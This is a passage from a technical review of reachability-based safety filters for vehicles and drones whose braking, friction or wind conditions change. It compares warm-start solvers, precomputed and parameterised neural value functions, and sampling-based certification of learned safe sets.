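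El-Kebir and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their examples. They simulated a 45-metre ship whose rudder could turn only 20 degrees to either side instead of 25. When the ship also slowed down by 5 per cent, its reachable set shifted as well as shrank, and the trimmed set missed a large part of it. In another example, a system with five state variables lost 10 per cent of its control authority. After only 0.25 units of time, the trimmed set covered 88 per cent of the true range in the best variable and 58 per cent in the worst. Those figures use a separate bound for each variable, and with one combined bound for all five, coverage fell to between 19 and 53 per cent.

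The method is fast because, for the systems analysed, its computation grows linearly with the number of state variables, whereas computation on a grid grows exponentially. However, the result shows only which states the system can reach at a given time. It doesn't show whether the path to them avoids obstacles and, unlike a value function, it doesn't supply a safe controller.

### Before the new set is ready

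The methods differ in the information they need about a change and in how safe their unfinished results are:

| Method | Information needed | Safety of unfinished results |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start after a safety-decreasing change | New dynamics and new U, D and L | Too optimistic until the solver converges |
| Warm start after a safety-enhancing change | The same | Safe throughout, if the old set was safe |
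| SafeAdapt-RefineCBF and HJ-Patch | The same | Number of false-positive states never rises |
| Trimmed forward reachable set | Limits on the size of the change in the controls and the dynamics | No result until the calculation ends, which is soon |

After a safety-decreasing change, the exactness theorem holds because the solver starts above the exact answer and comes down to it. Every version the filter receives before it gets there therefore still contains false-positive states. In the car example, a filter using the version for a two-second horizon starts braking at 41 metres, when the car needs 50.

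The theorem by Tonkens and colleagues guarantees that false-positive states never increase, but it also doesn't guarantee that the robot stays safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, is in a false-positive state as soon as its brakes weaken. After one second of horizon, the boundary has moved from 25 to 34 metres, so the function now correctly labels the car's state as unsafe. There are fewer false-positive states, but the car will still hit the wall.

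They suggest sending the robot towards the nearest safe state and also having the filter account for how fast the solver's updates lower h. If one pass of the solver lowers h at the car's state by a metre and the time step is 0.1 seconds, the filter would add 10 metres per second to its calculation of how fast h is falling and brake harder to compensate. This may require more braking than the car can provide.

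In the 2021 method by Herbert and colleagues, the drone stays inside an inner contour of the old value function until the new set is ready. The contour is at a level where the measured wind is still within the old bound. This worked in their simulation because the wind blew only in one corner of the room, but a fault in the vehicle itself affects it everywhere. For example, a moving car that has lost half its braking can't stay on any contour of its old value function, because V falls at half the car's speed even under full braking.

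The remaining protection is to finish the update quickly. If the car's brakes weaken 60 metres from the wall, it must start braking within half a second, and the solver must cover five seconds of horizon in that time. The solver must therefore run at least ten times faster than real time, even if the change is detected instantly. In the hardware tests by Tonkens and colleagues, each pass covered 0.1 seconds of horizon and the solver completed at most five passes a second, so it ran at no more than half real-time speed. At that rate, the car would start braking about 32 metres from the wall and hit it at 12.1 m/s, compared with 14.1 m/s without an update.

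A car with two state variables needs a much smaller grid than those robots. The solver by Weekly and Bayen, described at the start, solves problems with three or four variables from scratch in a fraction of a second, so warm starting may no longer matter much for systems this small. With more variables, the solver is still too slow for a fault that leaves half a second to respond.

A system can avoid the optimistic phase if it starts the solver from a function that is already safe under the new conditions. Tonkens and colleagues proved that every later version is then safe too, and the solver only has to make the function less conservative. After its brakes weaken, the car could start from the value function for braking at 4 m/s² or less, but it would need to have that function in memory before the fault occurred.

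## Preparing safe sets in advance for a range of conditions

Engineers can do the long computation of the safe set for weak brakes before deployment and store the result in the car's memory. If the brakes weaken, the car only has to look up that set and switch to it.

### One set for the worst case

The simplest way to prepare is to compute one safe set for the worst conditions the engineer expects. If the car's brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 8 m/s², the engineer computes V for 4 m/s² and the filter always uses it. If the brakes then weaken within that range, this creates no false-positive states, and nobody has to detect the change.

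This makes the car slower on every dry road. At 20 m/s, the filter intervenes 50 metres from the wall, although 25 would be enough. If the filter brakes no harder than it must, the car takes 5 seconds to stop, compared with 3.75 seconds if it coasts to 25 metres and then brakes fully. With only 25 metres of clear road ahead, the highest safe speed falls from 20 to 14.1 m/s. If the range also includes ice, which limits braking to about 1 m/s², that speed falls to about 7 m/s.

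In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) found a similar drawback for a simulated drone that had to visit goals between tall buildings, where the wind was strongest near the ground. A filter that assumed the maximum wind everywhere prevented every violation, but the drone often never left the safe region where it started. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) makes a related argument about random disturbances, which a worst-case analysis treats as adversarial. The paper instead computes the states from which a system succeeds with a chosen probability.

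For some quantities, such as tyre friction on a race track, neither end of the range is the worst case. A filter that assumes too little grip can also fail. An engineer can then treat friction as a disturbance that may take any value in the range at every instant. The resulting guarantee holds without measuring friction, but it allows for friction that jumps back and forth between the extremes, so the safe set may be very small.

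Taking the lowest V over the range is less cautious, but it doesn't give the same guarantee. In the crossed-wires example, a point accelerates at b·u, and b is either 1 or −1. V is the same for both, so the lowest V is too. Many states in which the point is moving towards the forbidden band therefore count as safe, but they are safe only if the controller has the right value of b. If b can change sign at any instant, the best command is zero, and the only safe states are those in which the point is still or moving away from the band.

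### The parameter as an extra state

Engineers can also store several safe sets and choose among them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Database-Driven Safe Flight-Envelope Protection for Impaired Aircraft*, did this for a simulated Cessna Citation with damage to the rudder, the left wing or both. They computed an envelope for each case by reachability analysis, and a classifier picked the case that matched the aircraft's behaviour. To diagnose the damage, the software has to move the controls, which is risky in a damaged aircraft, so it starts with movements small enough for the most conservative envelope in the database and makes larger ones as the diagnosis improves.

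Such a database grows quickly, since covering ten values for each of three quantities takes 1,000 sets. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024) warns that an aircraft would have to carry massive databases and that interpolation between the stored envelopes could be inaccurate.

Borquez and colleagues replace the database with one neural network, in three steps:

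1. They add the changing quantity β to the state and give it the dynamics dβ/dt = 0.
2. They train a DeepReach network on random combinations of state, time and β.
3. During operation, the filter inserts the current β and uses the resulting value and its gradient.

If β is the car's maximum braking, the exact answer is V = s − v²/(2β). At 20 m/s, the boundary is at 25 metres for β = 8, 33.3 metres for β = 6 and 50 metres for β = 4.

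Where no such formula exists, the network learns V by minimising the loss

h = h₁ + λh₂

h₁ = | V(x, T; β) − l(x; β) |

h₂ = | min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, t; β), l(x; β) − V(x, t; β) } |

These are the two DeepReach penalties described earlier, one for the end condition and one for the residual of the variational inequality, but both now depend on β. λ sets their relative weight. Changing the failure set changes l, and changing the control or disturbance bounds changes H.

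Because β has a zero rate of change, H contains no term for the gradient with respect to β. The exact solution for β = 8 is therefore the same as if the engineer had solved that case alone. Combining the cases would not help a grid solver, but it does help a network, which can represent the tubes for similar values of β together because those tubes are similar.

In the two-vehicle problem Air3D, β changes the evader's maximum turn rate. Borquez and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 steps on the end condition alone and then for 100,000 steps while extending the horizon backwards. Training took 75 minutes on one graphics card, hardly longer than for a single turn rate. They used this network in the engine-failure experiment described earlier, and used the same method for the drifting landing pad and the walking person.

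The largest case Borquez and colleagues test has nine state variables and three parameters. A pursuer tries to make two other vehicles collide with it or with each other, and each parameter sets the collision distance for one pair. A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10²⁴ points in total. They show that the learned tube changes size with the parameters, but they don't report how accurate it is or how often vehicles that rely on it collide.

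### Friction, disturbance and track shape in one value function

Sahin and colleagues applied the idea to a car model with eight state variables. Their network takes as input the friction coefficient, from 0.4 to 2.0, and a number from 0 to 1 that scales the disturbance bound. It also takes the shape of the track, given as the left and right edges seen from the car, with a point every metre for 254 metres ahead. Part of the network compresses these edges into 64 numbers.

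They trained the network with a solver designed to work without the gradient of V, introduced in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). In systems of this type, the best setting for each control is usually one end of its range, so the solver simulates one short step with the control at each end and keeps the end that leads to the higher value. For the disturbance, it keeps the end that leads to the lower value.

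Training starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards in windows. For the car, each window lasts half a second, and together they cover 12 seconds. Before fixing a window, the solver compares its values with simulated trajectories. It gives extra weight to states that the network labels safe but that lead to failure in simulation. This discourages false positives but doesn't rule them out.

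Sahin and colleagues trained one version on 27 racing tracks and tested it in simulation on 11 tracks with different shapes. With the correct friction value, the car stayed on the track in all 30 runs at each of six friction levels. Even with no failures in these 180 runs, the true failure rate could be about 1.7 per cent.

They compared this network with networks trained for each test track, and with a more cautious filter that uses the lowest V over a band of friction values 10 per cent either side of the supplied one. Neither alternative had any failures. The table gives the share of commands that the filter changed and the average speed in metres per second:

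| Friction | Changed, one network | Changed, 10% band | Speed, one network | Speed, 10% band | Speed, trained for the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 78.3% | 78.1% | 5.32 | 5.15 | 5.30 |
| 0.6 | 74.1% | 76.3% | 8.93 | 8.21 | 8.99 |
| 0.92 | 74.2% | 72.3% | 13.07 | 12.66 | 13.16 |
| 1.2 | 70.5% | 72.8% | 14.96 | 14.87 | 14.99 |
| 1.6 | 70.4% | 73.7% | 16.84 | 16.75 | 16.91 |
| 2.0 | 69.9% | 75.9% | 18.91 | 18.61 | 18.98 |

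Training for the track made little difference. Intervention rates stayed within 1.2 percentage points of those in the table, and speeds stayed within 0.09 m/s. All these intervention rates are high partly because the ordinary controller was deliberately bad. Training a network for each friction value increased speed by up to 0.45 m/s, so it seems harder for one network to cover different friction values than different track shapes.

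The speeds also show roughly how much a worst-case set would slow the car. If it always had to drive as if the friction were 0.4, it would be limited to about 5 m/s, even on roads where it could safely average 13 or 19 m/s.

The 10 per cent band lowered speed by 8 per cent at a friction of 0.6, but by less than 1 per cent at 1.2 and 1.6. Sahin and colleagues tested the band only when it was centred on the correct friction value. The comparison therefore measures how much the band reduces speed, but not how much it helps when the supplied value is wrong.

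Tests on the full-size car compared three versions of the network: one trained on the test site's own courses, one trained only on racing tracks, and one trained on racing tracks and then adjusted with data from the site. An autonomous driver completed ten laps with each version on an oval course. The average lap times were 18.43, 18.08 and 17.85 seconds, a spread of 3.1 per cent. On a bean-shaped course, the first two versions differed by 0.08 seconds. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session.

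These drives support the claim that the network works on a course it wasn't trained on, although they cover only two courses. They don't test its adaptation to friction, because every session was on dry pavement. The evidence for that adaptation comes entirely from simulation.

### Conditions that change within the horizon

Setting dβ/dt = 0 also assumes that the car's braking capability stays constant, so the value function for β = 8 applies to a car whose brakes deliver 8 m/s² throughout the horizon.

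Suppose that the last 30 metres of road before the wall are icy enough to limit braking to 4 m/s², and the car approaches at 20 m/s. On the dry part, its sensors report 8 m/s², and V is positive all the way to the ice. When the car reaches the ice, the sensors report 4 m/s², and V drops to −20 metres. The car hits the wall at 12.6 m/s, the same speed as when its brakes weakened at that distance, even though the filter used the right parameter value at every moment.

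Tonkens, Yip and colleagues tested this weakness with their simulated drone, which descended between the buildings as the wind grew stronger. One filter received a new wind measurement four times a second and used it to switch between safe sets for different wind strengths. Each set was based on the assumption that the wind would stay at its current strength.

Their alternative uses the rate at which the wind is growing as the parameter. It also needs a region in which the drone can stay safe even in the strongest wind, in this case the open air above the buildings. If the wind bound is now d, its maximum is d_max and it grows at a rate r, the drone has

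t = (d_max − d) / r

seconds to return. With a current wind of 2 m/s, a maximum of 5 m/s and growth of 0.5 m/s every second, that is six seconds. The filter then checks whether the drone can get back within that time while the wind keeps growing at this rate.

They ran each filter 50 times, with ten goals per run. They computed some value functions on a grid and learned others with a neural network:

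| Filter | Runs with a violation | Average closest distance to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum wind everywhere, grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Switches between wind strengths, grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Uses rate of growth, grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Switches between wind strengths, neural | 90% | 1.19 |
| Uses rate of growth, neural | 34% | 1.02 |

The switching filters failed in nearly every run, even with an accurate grid solution. The test was hard for them because the goals drew the drone towards stronger wind. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the neural version's 34 per cent violation rate to errors in the learned values, and many of those violations happened away from the wind.

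Real Crazyflie drones crashed in four of five trials with the neural switching filter and in none of five with the filter that uses the rate of growth. The researchers simulated wind by altering the position measurements because real gusts affected such small drones too unevenly. Zero crashes in five trials is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 45 per cent.

The rate of growth can change too. A filter that always used the fastest possible rate would remain safe if the engineers had a correct limit on how sharply the wind varies from place to place. Tonkens and colleagues found this too restrictive and used the most recently measured rate instead, so a drone that flies round a corner into a much sharper change in wind can still have too little time to return.

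### Wrong values and values outside the trained range

The lookup also needs the right parameter value. If the car's brakes can deliver 4 m/s² but the filter looks up 6, it intervenes at 33.3 metres when the car needs 50 to stop. The friction tests described earlier showed the same problem on a race track. If the engineer knows that an estimate of 6 may be 10 per cent too high, the filter can look up 5.4 and intervene at 37 metres. This works for brakes because weaker brakes are always worse. Borquez and colleagues leave uncertain parameters to future work.

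For Lin and colleagues' four-legged robot, the parameter is the estimated disturbance bound. The software collects two seconds of recent disturbance estimates, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound two standard deviations above the average of the rest. This prevents one bad measurement from making the robot far too cautious. But a rare, strong push may be among the discarded estimates, so the bound describes typical recent disturbances, not the true worst case.

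The value must also lie in the range used for training. Sahin and colleagues trained down to a friction coefficient of 0.4, well above the values for snow and ice given earlier. A neural network still returns a number for ice, without any warning that it is unreliable. Software can easily check whether a value is in range, but the car still needs a safe response to the ice.

### Checking a learned tube by simulation

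Even with the right parameter value, a learned V is only approximate. Lin and Bansal's method in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* tests V by simulating the safe controller derived from it. If the network labels a state safe, a simulation that starts there and uses this controller should avoid failure. If it does, the state is safe, because the best possible controller would do at least as well.

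Let δ be the highest value that the network gives to any state from which its controller fails. Every state with a value above δ is then safe. Finding δ exactly would require a search of the whole state space, so Lin and Bansal estimate it by sampling, a technique called scenario optimisation:

1. They sample N random states with values above the current δ and simulate each one.
2. If some fail, they raise δ to the highest value among the failures and repeat.
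3. If none fail, they stop.

Let ε be the share of unsafe states that they accept in the final set, and p the probability that an unlucky sample makes the result wrong. The sample is large enough if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/p) + 1)

For ε = 0.001 and p = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683 simulations. Near-certainty takes relatively few extra simulations because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but making ε ten times smaller makes N ten times larger.

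On a collision problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, the correction removed 26 per cent of the states that the network had labelled safe. About five of a million new samples from the remaining set failed. On a well-trained network for one vehicle with three variables, δ was slightly negative, which meant that the network had labelled too few states safe, and the check enlarged the safe set.

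If the network learns one region badly, the safe set can shrink everywhere, because the method applies the same correction δ to all states. Lin and Bansal stopped training one network early, and most of its errors occurred near a single heading. When they divided the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the safe set grew by 35 per cent.

Their later method, in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, accepts some failures in the sample. If k of N simulations fail, the certified ε is the smallest value for which

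Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ p

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if a share ε of the set is unsafe. In the three-vehicle problem, they found 731 failures among 3,684,118 samples, about one in 5,000. Lowering the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the volume of the certified set by about 45 per cent.

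Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on test samples to bound errors on new samples, leads to the same formula. Lin and Bansal prove that the version of conformal prediction they use is a special case of scenario optimisation.

Both methods check systems without disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave the worst-case disturbance to future work. If there is a disturbance, a successful simulation no longer proves that the state is safe, since a different disturbance might have caused a failure.

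The certified share is also an average over randomly chosen states. A least restrictive filter allows the vehicle to drive up to the boundary of the safe set, where errors in V matter most. A vehicle that spends much of its time there can enter the unsafe 0.026 per cent of states far more often than random sampling suggests.

### From one checked condition to a range

A check at a friction coefficient of 0.92 samples states only at that coefficient. The network's values at 0.5 can have quite different errors, which the simulations would not detect. Sahin and colleagues therefore call their tube uncertified, and point out that existing checks usually apply to one fixed set of dynamics and constraints.

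The obvious extension is to sample the parameter as well as the state, but the resulting guarantee holds only on average over the parameter. Suppose a check with friction values spread evenly from 0.4 to 2.0 certifies that at most 1 per cent of the samples are unsafe. The failure rate could still be 10 per cent for every friction value between 0.40 and 0.56 and zero elsewhere. A car on a slippery road would stay in that lower range, and face the 10 per cent failure rate, for the whole journey.

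Sampling from the safe set makes this worse. A vehicle has fewer safe states on a slippery road, so fewer of the samples come from the conditions that leave the least room for error.

Lin and colleagues calibrated their robot's network across many conditions. The 0.49-metre margin described earlier comes from a comparison with grid solutions at ten million points, which also gave margins for other error rates:

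| Share of points not covered | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 m |
| 1% | 0.49 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m |

Reducing the share from 1 to 0.1 per cent doubles the margin, which was already too large for narrow corridors. All ten million points came from 100 random layouts, each with its own disturbance bound. The theorem covers new points from those layouts. Whether it applies to a real building depends on how closely the building resembles them.

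An engineer can instead check several parameter values separately. Checking nine friction values with 75,683 samples each would take about 680,000 simulations per round. For a quantity like braking strength, the filter can then round down to the nearest checked value. A car that can brake at 5.3 m/s², for example, can safely use the set checked for 5 m/s². Rounding doesn't work for friction on a race track, so there the engineer would need a proven limit on how much V can change between the checked values.

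Formal verification proves a property for every point in a region instead of checking samples, and the region could include a range of parameter values. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes learned filters with proofs of this type on four standard test problems. When verification finds a counterexample, the method trains the network further on it. Nobody has yet published such a proof for a network as large as the one in the racing study.

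### Changes that nobody parameterised

Every prepared set depends on someone having anticipated the change. The network for Air3D covers an evader that turns more slowly, but has no input for steering that sticks to one side or works in reverse. Borquez and colleagues list changes that can't be expressed as parameters among the open problems. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* notes that a database of envelopes can't accommodate unpredicted failures. In a system like that of Zhang and colleagues, the classifier could also match unfamiliar damage to the nearest case it has, and so select an envelope that is too large.

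More parameters would cover more changes, but each one adds a dimension that the network has to learn and someone has to check. Changes can also occur together, and separate tests of weak brakes and strong wind don't show how accurate the network is when both happen at once.

A general disturbance bound covers some unforeseen changes. In Lin and colleagues' model, disturbances act on every state variable, so a large enough bound can contain any error in the robot's motion, whatever its cause. This helped their robot on an oily tarpaulin, although the model doesn't represent oil.

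The network covers turning disturbances of only up to 2 radians per second, which is also the robot's maximum turning rate. If a fault reversed the steering, a full left turn would become a full right turn, an error of 4 radians per second, or twice the largest disturbance in the training data. Retraining with a larger bound wouldn't help, because a disturbance of 2 radians per second can already cancel any turn the robot makes.

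The definition of failure can omit some dangers too. Sahin and colleagues track only the car's centre of gravity, so a car 1.8 metres wide could have its outer wheels 0.9 metres over the edge and still count as safe. Their definition also excludes rolling over, overheating and tyre wear, so the filter would accept a command that keeps the car on the track but tips it over.
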